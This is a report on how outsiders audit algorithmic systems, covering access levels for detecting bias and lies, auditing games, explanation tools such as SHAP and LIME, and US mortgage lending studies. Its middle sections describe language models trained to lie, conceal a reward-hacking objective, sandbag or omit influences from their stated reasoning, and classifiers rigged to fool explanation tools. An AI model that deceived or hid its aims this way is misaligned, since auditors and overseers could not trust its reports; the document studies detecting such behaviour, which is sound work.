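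More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. More access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. With 100 queries and a large probe, the classifiers' yes-or-no answers were enough for an accurate estimate, and seeing the hidden layers added little.

The sizes of these effects may be different in real audits. A real auditor rarely has a thousand similar models with known gaps to learn from, and would more likely count approvals in each group, which takes thousands of cases to measure the gap precisely. The ranking of the resources is more likely to hold, because the gap is by definition a difference between averages of the model's outputs. Once the auditor has the outputs, the main source of error is having too few of them.

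However, the experiment did not test everything that white-box access can include. The probe had hidden-layer data only for the limited set of queries. An auditor with the model's parameters could run the model on every applicant they had records for, without a query limit. White-box access would then help a fairness audit by supplying more outputs, even if the auditor never looked at a hidden layer.

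### Detecting false answers

All of this assumes that the company reports the model's real answers. In the second task, half of the reported answers were false, and the probe had to identify which. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers for this task and gave the probe between 1 and 1,400 queries per classifier.

The probe was scored by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one. For example, if a detector gives three false answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two genuine answers scores of 0.5 and 0.2, there are six ways to pair a false answer with a genuine one. The false answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets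 1.

The probe scored about 0.5 when it had only the yes-or-no answers, regardless of its size or the number of queries. A false "yes" looks the same as a genuine one, so the probe could not identify it without already having the answer the model should have given.

Access helped more than extra data or computing capacity. Averaged over all the amounts of data and computing capacity, the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the layer nearest the input added 0.05, and the middle layer added almost nothing. More data made little difference beyond about 100 queries per classifier, and more computing capacity rarely helped.

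Even with full access, the average AUROC reaches only about 0.69. That average includes settings with a single query per classifier, where no level of access worked, so a well-resourced auditor would do better. Goyal and colleagues argue that many layers of internal activity would be harder for a developer to fake than one answer. They did not test a developer who alters the internal activity specifically to hide the deception. Cryptographic proofs that each answer came from a model the developer had committed to in advance would address the same problem without showing the auditor any internals.

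### Detecting lies by language models

The third task used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked each model whether a simple statement was true, such as "Bishkek is the name of a city." Some conversations included an instruction to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had this instruction and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

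The table gives the average AUROC over the four models, using the largest probe.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts gave a slightly better result (0.92) than 3,000 transcripts without any hidden layers (0.90), so thirty times as much data did not fully make up for the missing access. Almost all of the benefit came from a single layer, which matters for negotiations because a company that would not reveal its whole model might agree to reveal one layer. The strictly black-box score is 0.86, because word probabilities already count as grey-box access.

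Small differences in AUROC can mean large differences in how many honest replies a detector wrongly flags. Suppose the detector's scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, and the auditor wants to catch 90% of the lies. At an AUROC of 0.90, the detector would wrongly flag about 30% of honest replies. At 0.98, it would flag about 5%, which is still too many if lies are rare. If one reply in 100 were a lie, about 85% of the replies that the better detector flagged would be honest.

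The value of access also depended on the model. With 3,000 transcripts and a smaller probe, the text alone gave an AUROC of 0.78 for Mistral's model and 0.91 for Google's Gemma. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Gemma. A regulator that based an access requirement on tests of one model could therefore require too much or too little access to another.

The comparison also understates what black-box auditors can do. The probe received little more than a compressed count of the words in the text, so it could not check whether a reply was correct. A human auditor could look up whether Bishkek is a city and catch nearly every lie of this kind from the reply alone. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are lower bounds, because another method might do better with the same resources.

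Goyal and colleagues also tested their trained probes on types of lie that an auditor cannot recognise from the transcript, even by looking up the answer, because they depend on what the model believes. In some, a user stated a harmful purpose, and the model falsely denied knowing an answer or deliberately chose a wrong one. In others, the model gave the opposite of its usual description of its own character.

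On these new types, the average AUROC fell to 0.67, even with full access and 3,000 transcripts. For Meta's Llama, it ranged from 0.81 on false self-descriptions to 0.49 on deliberately wrong choices, which is no better than guessing. More access sometimes made the results worse. On the wrong choices, the probe for Llama scored 0.57 with text and word probabilities, but 0.49 when it also had access to the hidden layers. With hidden-layer access, more transcripts also slightly reduced the average score on new types of lie.

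Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probe may partly have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to deceive, which may be absent when a model lies for another reason. This is a serious problem for real audits because an auditor worried about a new kind of deception is unlikely to have thousands of labelled examples of it, and a detector trained on another kind may give false reassurance.

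### Searching for a hidden objective

In these three tasks, the auditor knew what to look for. Researchers use auditing games to study cases where the auditor does not. They train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and auditors try to find it without being told what it is.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game. They trained a language model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in how it was graded, and to conceal this objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four human teams discovered the objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send queries failed.

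This fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but it is weak evidence. Even if access made no difference and one of four equally skilled teams was bound to fail, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the least access. The comparison also combines access to the training data with access to the model's internals, so the successful teams might have found the objective by searching the data alone.

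Sheshadri and colleagues note that Jordan Taylor and colleagues ran a later game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Human teams are expensive and cannot repeat a game once they know the answer, so researchers have started using AI agents as auditors. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent chat access, data analysis tools and interpretability tools for making sense of a model's internal activity. The agent solved Marks and colleagues' game 13% of the time.

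Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment on a much larger scale. They gave models 14 different hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. They produced four versions of each by combining two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess, for a total of 56 models. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

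With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools, none of which used the audited model's internals, raised this to 51.6–58.0%. Each had a second AI model write many varied prompts. In the most successful tool, the audited model continued pieces of raw text. In the other two, it wrote the user's side of a conversation or continued a reply whose opening words the auditor had supplied.

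White-box tools were less successful. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. When models had learned from example conversations instead, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with white-box tools than with chat alone.

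Extra information can make an auditor worse, even though the auditor could ignore it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often followed false leads. One tool altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered model often confessed to problems it did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. The agent's overall success rate with this tool was 22.3%. In other cases, a tool produced good evidence but the agent misunderstood it. For example, one model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A white-box tool identified internal features related to competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general coding questions and missed the cheating.

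Some behaviours were much easier to find with white-box tools than with chat alone. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 investigations with chat alone and in 14 of 16 with a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words. However, it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 with each of two black-box tools.

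The type of access hardly mattered for the hardest models to audit, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confession. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average success rate was 22.2%.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) found a similar ranking in tests on models trained to hide a fact. In one experiment, the model gave advice suited to the user's gender but denied knowing it. In two of the three settings, black-box tools that supplied part of the conversation let an AI auditor guess the secret more than 90% of the time. White-box tools also helped in most settings, but less. One reason is that a model can refuse to answer without using the secret, so its internal activity at that moment may contain no trace of it.

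These "black-box" tools never look inside the model, but they need more access than an ordinary chat window gives, because the auditor has to control parts of the conversation that a user cannot edit there. A company that gives auditors only its public product would therefore withhold some of the most effective tools in these experiments, even though it could provide them without revealing the model's parameters or internal activity.

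### How far artificial secrets resemble real ones

Auditing games need a planted secret so that researchers can check the auditor's conclusion, but planting it can make it unusually easy or hard to find. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their three types of model without mixing in unrelated conversations. White-box tools looked unrealistically effective on one type, because the narrow training had left strong traces of the secret in the model's internal activity. Much of that advantage disappeared once they added these conversations to the training data.

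Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may have the same weakness, because a behaviour that emerges gradually during normal training might leave less obvious traces. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether a tool that helps find implanted behaviours would help find naturally occurring ones.

Other features of these games favour black-box methods. If an auditor can extract a model's secret through clever prompting, white-box tools can add little. *Pando* (2026) describes this as a confounder in tests of interpretability tools. The tools might be more valuable for a model whose secret no prompt can reveal, which is also the kind of model that would worry auditors most. The choice of agent could matter too, because Claude Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models and a more capable one might make better use of noisy evidence from a model's internals.

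### Which parts of the dispute are settled

O'Neil is right about approval gaps. An auditor with enough genuine decisions can measure the gap without looking inside the model, for a reason that applies to large systems as well as to the small classifiers in the experiment.

O'Neil's view that the model's reasoning does not matter is harder to defend when the company supplies the evidence and has a motive to mislead. An auditor who sees only yes-or-no answers could not detect false ones. O'Neil often works with regulators and enforcement agencies, which, unlike independent researchers, can demand records and threaten penalties. That threat probably deters falsification better than any detector in these experiments would.

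The results on hidden behaviour support a weaker claim than the one Casper and colleagues make. White-box access lets an auditor try more techniques, and it clearly helped to detect lies of a familiar kind. With the tools available in early 2026, it did not reliably help an AI agent find a behaviour that nobody had described to it. Given these results, it makes sense to ask auditors who request white-box access which methods they plan to use and whether those methods have worked on several kinds of model. Better tools could make access more useful, so the results are a poor reason to deny it permanently.

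The experiments provide the least evidence about outside-the-box access, although both sides depend on it. O'Neil needs decision records, and Casper and colleagues want training data, documentation and internal test results. In Marks and colleagues' game, the auditors who received training data also had access to the parameters. Goyal and colleagues say their method could be extended to training data, documentation and deployment logs. A simpler test would give half the teams in an auditing game the developer's internal test results and compare how often each half finds the problem.

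## Tests of explanations and of simple models

Few outsiders get as much access as the auditors in these experiments. More often, a company gives them an explanation, such as a list of the inputs that mattered most to a decision or a short summary of how the model behaves. An explanation helps outsiders assess a model only if it matches the model and people can use it to find faults. Researchers have tested whether explanations meet both conditions, mostly with credit models. They have also tested the main alternative, replacing the complex model with one simple enough to read.

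### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP, one of the most common explanation tools, assigns each of the model's inputs a share of the difference between one applicant's predicted risk and the average. It adapts a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

Suppose a lender's model predicts a 20% risk of default on average, and 28% for an applicant with late payments, high debt and a long credit history. SHAP estimates what the model would predict from only some of these facts by averaging its predictions over other applicants' values for the rest.

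| Facts included | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Late payments | 26% |
| High debt | 24% |
| Late payments and high debt | 40% |
| All three | 28% |

The long credit history lowers the risk by 12 points whatever the other facts are, so its SHAP value is −12. Late payments add 6 points if they come before high debt in the calculation and 16 points if they come after it. SHAP averages over every possible order, which gives late payments a value of 11 and high debt a value of 9. The three values add up to 8 points, the difference between 28% and 20%.

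Late payments and high debt together add 20 points, but 10 of these arise only because the applicant has both. SHAP splits those 10 points equally between the two, so the list of values does not show that the combination matters. *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), from the nonprofit research organisation FinRegLab, gives the realistic example that late mortgage payments might signal a much greater risk when the mortgage is large.

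A lender also has to turn the values into reasons. If it ranks them by size and ignores the sign, the main reason it gives for refusing this applicant is the long credit history, which counted in the applicant's favour. If it ranks them from the most positive down, it gives late payments and high debt as the reasons.

SHAP software can only approximate SHAP values for a large model, because 652 inputs can be combined in more than 10¹⁹⁶ ways. LIME, another common tool, samples cases similar to an applicant's, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the closest cases the most weight. The inputs that matter most in that formula become the explanation.

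### Whether explanations match the model

Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested such tools on credit models in a joint project of FinRegLab and Stanford's business school. Seven technology companies took part with tools they sold to lenders, and the researchers added open-source versions of SHAP and LIME. The researchers built four models from credit bureau records to predict credit card default. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 inputs. A larger neural network and a model made of many decision trees (XGBoost) used 652 inputs.

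Nobody knows the true reasons behind a complex model's prediction, so the tests had to be indirect. The researchers took 3,000 applicants with a predicted risk above 10%, their cutoff for refusal, and used each tool to identify four inputs behind each refusal. They then looked for another applicant with very similar values for those inputs. If the model would accept that applicant, something other than those inputs must have caused the refusal. They also changed the four inputs in the refused applicant's favour to see how far the predicted risk fell.

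| How the four inputs were chosen (complex models) | Lookalikes the model would accept | Change in predicted risk | Refused applicants who would then be accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values (4 tools) | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME (3 tools) | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 0 | 2% |

The LIME tools were barely better than chance, and improving the inputs they identified slightly raised the predicted risk on average. Two other tools ranked SHAP values by absolute size. Both did worse than the tools that used only positive values, and with one of the two, the model would have accepted 24% of the lookalikes.

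The LIME tools did much better on the logistic regression. The model would have accepted 18% of their lookalikes, compared with 27% for random inputs, and improving the inputs they named cut the predicted risk by 12 points. They probably did better because LIME fits a linear formula, which suits a logistic regression. Good results on a simple model are therefore not enough reason for an auditor to trust a tool on a complex one.

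Even the inputs that the best tools identified had little effect when the researchers changed only those inputs. A model with hundreds of inputs puts little weight on any one of them, and many carry similar information. A lookalike who matches the applicant on four inputs tends to match on dozens of related ones too, which would explain why these tools did well on one test but the inputs they identified had little effect in the other. Their explanations are better read as pointing to a part of the applicant's credit record than as listing four separate causes.

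The tools' results also differed from each other. On the complex models, two tools that used positive SHAP values shared an average of 1.8 of their four inputs, and two LIME tools shared 0.3. Some of these differences are trivial, since one tool might select payments 30 days late and another payments 60 days late. Blattner, Stark and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement between the better tools disappears once related inputs are grouped, but their figures only partly support this. With the inputs sorted into 14 types, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, agreement between the better tools rose only from 1.8 to 2.25. It reached 3.1 when the inputs were sorted by loan product, but with just four categories many matches would be coincidence. The inputs that these tools listed in the same position did have an average correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.17 for random pairs.

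These tests also depend on nobody trying to fool the tool. SHAP and LIME both query the model about artificial applicants. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) by building classifiers that decided real cases by race but detected the artificial ones and decided those without using race. The tools then often identified a harmless input as the main reason for the decisions. An auditor who receives explanations from a company that may want to mislead them would need to check the explanations against the company's actual decisions.

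### What an applicant can do with an explanation

The researchers asked the companies for four reasons because, under US law, an adverse action notice should generally give no more than four. They also asked for a realistic way for each refused applicant to qualify within a year, which the law does not require.

For the logistic regression, the suggested changes would have reversed 80% of refusals on average. For the XGBoost model, they would have reversed 36%, and the average applicant would have had to make 62 changes. One tool's suggestions would have reversed 98% of that model's refusals, but they required an average of 235 changes per applicant. Many suggestions were also unrealistic. For the larger neural network, 43% of the proposed changes went beyond anything the researchers had seen a borrower achieve in a year.

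For about a third of applicants, none of the four inputs that a company named as reasons for refusal appeared in the path to approval it proposed. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, because an applicant can't undo a past default. The sample also included people so far above the cutoff that no small set of changes would have helped them. Still, the mismatch means that an accurate notice can be of little use to the applicant.

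### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A regulator or a fair lending team may want to know which inputs cause a gap between groups, and the better tools could identify these too. The researchers tested this by giving both groups the same distribution of an input and recalculating the adverse impact ratio. The inputs that SHAP-based tools ranked highest reduced the disparity more than random inputs in 98% of comparisons. For three tools that did not measure the importance of inputs, the figure was 19%.

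Lenders have traditionally gone on to drop those inputs, aiming to find a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model that serves the lender's business purpose about as well but with a smaller disparity. In disparate impact cases, a plaintiff could win by showing that such a model existed. Regulation B no longer includes this test, but the idea remains useful to auditors, because a disparity is harder to defend if the lender could have avoided it with little loss to its business purpose.

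Dropping the inputs did not work. It significantly reduced accuracy and barely improved fairness, as Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) report in a shorter paper with the same title. The remaining inputs probably carried much of the same information. Automated searches did far better:

- Joint optimisation trains the model to be accurate and to keep the disparity small at the same time. By changing the weight on each aim, a lender gets a menu of models to choose from.
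- Adversarial debiasing uses another model to analyse the disparities in each version and feeds the result back into training.
- A third method tries many combinations of inputs and settings without using data on protected groups. A separate team can then measure the fairness of each model it produces.

No method was best for every model and every measure of disparity, but all three searches still worked on a new set of applicants with a different composition.

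*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) measures how much predictive performance a lending model loses when it is made fairer. The data are 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, and 15.2% of the borrowers defaulted within a year. A neural network had an AUROC of 0.792, which here is the chance that it gives a random defaulter a higher risk than a random borrower who repays. Its adverse impact ratio for a marginalised ethnic and socioeconomic group was only 0.58. Giving some training records more weight than others raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUROC by 0.011. Adversarial debiasing produced a ratio of 0.84 and an AUROC of 0.765.

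An outsider who knows which inputs drive a disparity still doesn't know whether the lender could have avoided it. It would be more useful for the lender to disclose which alternative models it tried, how accurate each was, and how large a disparity each produced. Outsiders can rarely work this out themselves, because they would need the training data and the means to build new models.

They would also need a standard for judging the record. In 2023, according to FinRegLab, US regulators had not settled how much accuracy a lender must give up, or what to do about a model that helps one group and harms another. Some of the people it consulted proposed counting any model as a genuine alternative if its accuracy falls within the range that the lender already accepts when it validates its models. This seems sensible because the lender sets that range for its own business reasons, although the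 lender could narrow it once regulators relied on it.

### A regulator who sees only a summary

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, ask how much a regulator could achieve with an explanation alone. Their regulator cannot take in the lender's whole model and sees only a linear regression that relates the model's credit scores to a few inputs. The lender wants accurate predictions, while the regulator also wants smaller differences between groups. The regulator chooses the inputs and sets the coefficients they must have. The lender can choose any model that meets those requirements.

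The result depends on which inputs the regulator chooses. A general explanation uses the inputs that best predict repayment, so it captures as much of the model's overall behaviour as possible. A targeted explanation uses those that best predict whether a borrower belongs to a minority. One input in the general explanation was the percentage of a borrower's past loans with late payments. In the lender's preferred model, an increase of 10 percentage points in this input was associated with a predicted default risk 2.6 points higher, other things equal. The regulator required a coefficient that reduced this to 1.4 points.

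The researchers tested the idea on about 300,000 credit bureau files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses. Each explanation used five of the 518 available inputs. The lender approved anyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%.

| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, unregulated | 4.55 | 0.093 |
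| Complex, general explanation | 0.87 | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted explanation | 0.04 | 0.103 |
| Five inputs, lender's choice | 1.79 | 0.110 |
| Five inputs, regulator's choice | 1.00 | 0.114 |

The targeted explanation almost eliminated the gap, and the regulated complex models were still more accurate than the models simple enough to read in full. The paper's introduction, like that of the July 2023 version, describes the simple model as reducing the gap "by only 1.0 percentage points", but in the results the regulator's preferred simple model reduces it *to* 1.0 points, a cut of about 3.5, and the lender's reduces it by about 2.8. Requiring a very simple model would therefore have removed most of the gap, and its main disadvantage was lower accuracy.

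In another test, of reliability, the regulator cared only about how well the model would predict defaults in a recession. Both kinds of explanation reduced the error from 0.178 to about 0.156, and targeting made almost no difference. The best simple model had an error of 0.175. This test is more artificial, because it assumes that 50,000 people whom lenders had recently turned down would all default in a recession and all repay otherwise.

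According to the theory behind these results, a fully readable model is best only if the regulator's ideal model is easier to summarise than the disagreement between regulator and lender. A narrow disagreement, for instance over a few inputs closely associated with race, favours a complex model with a targeted explanation. If the two sides disagree about almost everything, a short summary will miss most of the disagreement.

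To set the required coefficients, the regulator in this experiment needed to know what its own ideal model would look like, which the researchers worked out from the same data as the lender's model. Few real regulators could do this. The paper also notes that if the regulator can observe who belongs to which group, the best explanation focuses on group membership, which comes close to measuring the gap directly. A targeted explanation is most valuable to a regulator who cannot observe group membership or must act before the lender has made any decisions.

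Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025), in *Regulating Algorithms*, argue that the period between training and deployment is a good time to check a model. A regulator can intervene before the model harms anyone, and it can judge the lender's model separately from bad luck, such as a recession that raises defaults. Human loan officers rarely write down a complete policy in advance, so a regulator has no such opportunity with them. However, an early check may cost more than waiting for outcomes, and it is less informative if the eventual borrowers differ from those in the training data.

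### The case for models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that explaining complex models is the wrong approach to important decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation cannot match a complex model perfectly, because it would then be equivalent to the model and could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the reader doesn't know which ones.

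Rudin also argues that a model need not be complex to be accurate, at least for records with meaningful inputs such as income or previous arrests. (Images are harder.) Many models usually fit such records about equally well, and some are likely to be simple. Rudin's best-known example is a set of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which can take more than 100 inputs. Anyone can apply the rules by hand, so a defendant could spot a mistyped record that changed the result, a mistake that could easily go unnoticed with a secret formula.

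Rudin therefore argues that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if a readable model performs as well, and that a company selling a black box should at least have to report how accurate a readable model would be. The second proposal would help auditors even if Rudin is wrong about how often simple models perform as well, because auditors could see how much less accurate, if at all, a readable model would be in each case.

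In lending, the evidence suggests that simple models usually predict somewhat less well than complex ones. Blattner, Stark and colleagues built a logistic regression with an AUROC of 0.820, against 0.871 for the XGBoost model. Alcarva found 0.734 for a logistic regression and 0.792 for the neural network. In both cases, the complex model correctly ranks five or six more pairs of borrowers in every hundred.

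But a standard logistic regression is a weak test of Rudin's claim, which is about carefully built simple models. One of the companies in the FinRegLab study submitted a model with only 20 inputs, designed to be easier to interpret. The results do not identify the companies, but the least accurate of their six models had an AUROC of 0.844, so the 20-input model closed at least 47% of the gap between the logistic regression and XGBoost. The simple models of Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, with five inputs, are an even weaker test. Careful work could probably reduce the loss of accuracy from using a readable model in lending to a few pairs per hundred, and a lender would have to decide whether readability was worth that loss.

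A readable model isn't necessarily fair either. The logistic regression in Alcarva used no sensitive attributes, yet its adverse impact ratio was 0.67, below the four-fifths threshold that US agencies use in employment. Reading the whole formula wouldn't reveal this, because the ratio also depends on who applies. The more complex models in Alcarva were less fair, but Blattner, Stark and colleagues report that complex models in the FinRegLab study generally did better on both accuracy and disparity. An auditor therefore can't infer much about fairness from complexity alone.

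### Reasons stated by language models

A language model can produce an explanation of its own decision without any extra tool. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text looks like the evidence an auditor of a hiring system would want.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether language models discriminate in hiring. They used commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and several open models to decide which job candidates to interview, and varied the race and gender that the applications suggested. Earlier work had indicated that a simple instruction not to discriminate could eliminate group differences. They found that this stopped working when they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.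 Interview rates then differed by up to 12%. Any differences favoured Black candidates over white candidates and women over men.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal this. Even when the only clue was subtle, such as a candidate's college, the decisions shifted while the stated reasons looked neutral. An auditor could have read the reasoning for every application without finding anything wrong, but would have found the gap by comparing decisions on matched applications, which requires only black-box access.

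Karvonen and Marks then identified patterns of internal activity associated with race and gender in the open models, and held these at a neutral level while the models processed applications. The differences fell below 2.5% in every setting, and usually below 1%, with little effect on the models' general performance. This is good evidence that the models' internal representation of race and gender contributed to the differences. White-box access also let the researchers correct the differences, which instructions had failed to do.

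The same problem appears outside hiring. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the answer. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and that of DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. Both models are now old, so these percentages may not hold for current ones. But an auditor can repeat the test on any model whose reasoning is visible by changing one input, seeing whether the answer changes, and checking whether the reasoning mentions that input. Reasoning that reveals a bad motive is still useful evidence, but reasoning that shows none is much weaker evidence, because these models often left out what had influenced them.

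### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Rudin's argument assumes that people who can read a model will notice when it goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model's prediction. Some saw a model with two inputs and others a model with eight, and the researchers either displayed or hid the formula. The models made the same predictions, so any difference in people's behaviour came from the presentation.

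People who saw the formula with two inputs were better at predicting the model's output, but they were no more likely to follow its predictions when it was right. Displaying the formula also made people worse at correcting large mistakes. The model badly mispriced unusual apartments, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and people who saw only its prediction adjusted for this more often. The researchers suspect that the formula's numbers overloaded participants with information, so they paid less attention to how odd the apartment was.

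These were members of the public with little at stake, but trained professionals have had similar difficulties. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, had 457 clinicians diagnose patients from written cases and chest X-rays. On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if it also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its prediction. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points without highlighting and 9.1 points with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The highlighted areas could be irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have warned the clinicians, but most did not benefit from seeing them.

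Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 731 people who solved mazes with a simulated AI that sometimes gave the wrong exit. People followed wrong advice less often when the task was hard and the explanation made the route easy to verify, and also when a correct answer earned them more money. They could check a route by following it, but a loan officer can't check a credit refusal from a list of the inputs behind it, because knowing that late payments mattered most doesn't show whether the applicant would have repaid.

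## Statistical audits of lenders with loan records

An auditor with a lender's records can check how the lender treated groups of borrowers without needing an explanation of its model. Researchers have done this mainly with US mortgages, because federal law requires lenders to report them in detail. Their conclusions have changed as they gained access to more of the information lenders had.

### Public mortgage data

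The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 (HMDA) requires most lenders to report every application, with the applicant's race, sex and income and the lender's decision. For years the data lacked three facts that lenders said would explain differences in refusal rates: the applicant's debt payments as a share of income, the loan as a share of the property's value, and the credit score. The public file includes the first two starting with the 2018 data. Lenders report credit scores too, but the government withholds them from the public to protect applicants' privacy.

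*How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021) describes an investigation in which the news organisation The Markup used the new fields to analyse 2.4 million applications from 2019 for home-purchase loans without government insurance. The analysis used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of refusal vary with each factor while holding the others constant. With debts, income, loan size and other factors held constant, the odds of refusal were 1.8 times as high for Black applicants as for white applicants. The ratio was 1.7 for Native American applicants, 1.5 for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 1.4 for Latino applicants.

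These ratios compare odds, but Martinez describes them as how many times as "likely" a refusal was, which suggests probabilities. If lenders refuse 10% of white applicants, odds 1.8 times as high mean that they refuse 16.7% of comparable Black applicants, which is 1.7 times the white rate. The difference matters more for large ratios. Martinez describes lenders as 46 times as likely to refuse the most indebted applicants as the least indebted, but if they refused even 3% of the least indebted, 46 times that rate would exceed 100%.

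The public file is much less informative about individual lenders. More than 5,500 lenders reported applications in 2019, and nearly three-quarters reported fewer than 900. The analysis covered the 72 lenders with the most applications of the relevant kind and produced usable results for 26. At seven of these, the odds of refusal were at least twice as high for Black or Latino applicants as for similar white applicants.

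The Mortgage Bankers Association's *MBA Statement on The Markup's 'Flawed Analysis' of Mortgage Lending* objected that the analysis still left out the most important variables, credit scores and credit histories. It also objected to the exclusion of government-backed loans, which are designed for borrowers with low scores and small down payments. Among applicants for standard loans without government insurance, the median credit score was 35 points lower for Black applicants than for white applicants.

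A missing variable can produce a gap in refusal rates between groups even when the lender treats them alike. Suppose a lender refuses 5% of applicants with high credit scores and 25% of those with low scores, whatever their race. In group A 80% of applicants have high scores, and in group B 50% do. The lender then refuses 9% of A and 15% of B. An auditor who can't see the scores finds a gap of 6 percentage points, which disappears when applicants with similar scores are compared. This error, called omitted-variable bias, can also hide discrimination if the group that the lender treats worse is stronger on the missing variable.

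The lenders had the missing data. One of the seven, Fairway, told The Markup that its own analysis controlled for credit characteristics and found no significant disparities. Another, Movement Mortgage, cited an internal analysis but gave no specifics. Outsiders could not check either claim with public data.

### Interest rates and upfront costs

Auditors who lack data on some risk variables can study loans on which the lender bears little or no credit risk. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, guarantee mortgages for a fee that depends on the borrower's credit score and the ratio of the loan to the property's value. If two borrowers match on both, a difference in their interest rates should not reflect a difference in the lender's risk.

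Robert Bartlett and colleagues applied this idea to a dataset of guaranteed mortgages. *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* (2019), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes an early version of their study. Black and Latino borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (0.079 percentage points) more in interest than comparable borrowers on loans to buy a home, or about $158 in the first year of a $200,000 loan. The researchers estimated the total cost to minority borrowers at $765 million a year.

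The published version, *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022), gives a lower figure of over $450 million a year. The finding about algorithms also changed. In the early version, the gap on home-purchase loans was only 5.3 basis points at fintech lenders, which process applications online. In the published version, fintech and other lenders had similar gaps on mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, though fintech lenders had smaller gaps on some government-insured loans.

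Interest is only part of a mortgage's price. A borrower can pay "discount points", each equal to 1% of the loan, to get a lower rate, or accept a higher rate and receive cash towards the upfront costs. An auditor who sees only interest rates could mistake differences caused by this choice for unequal treatment.

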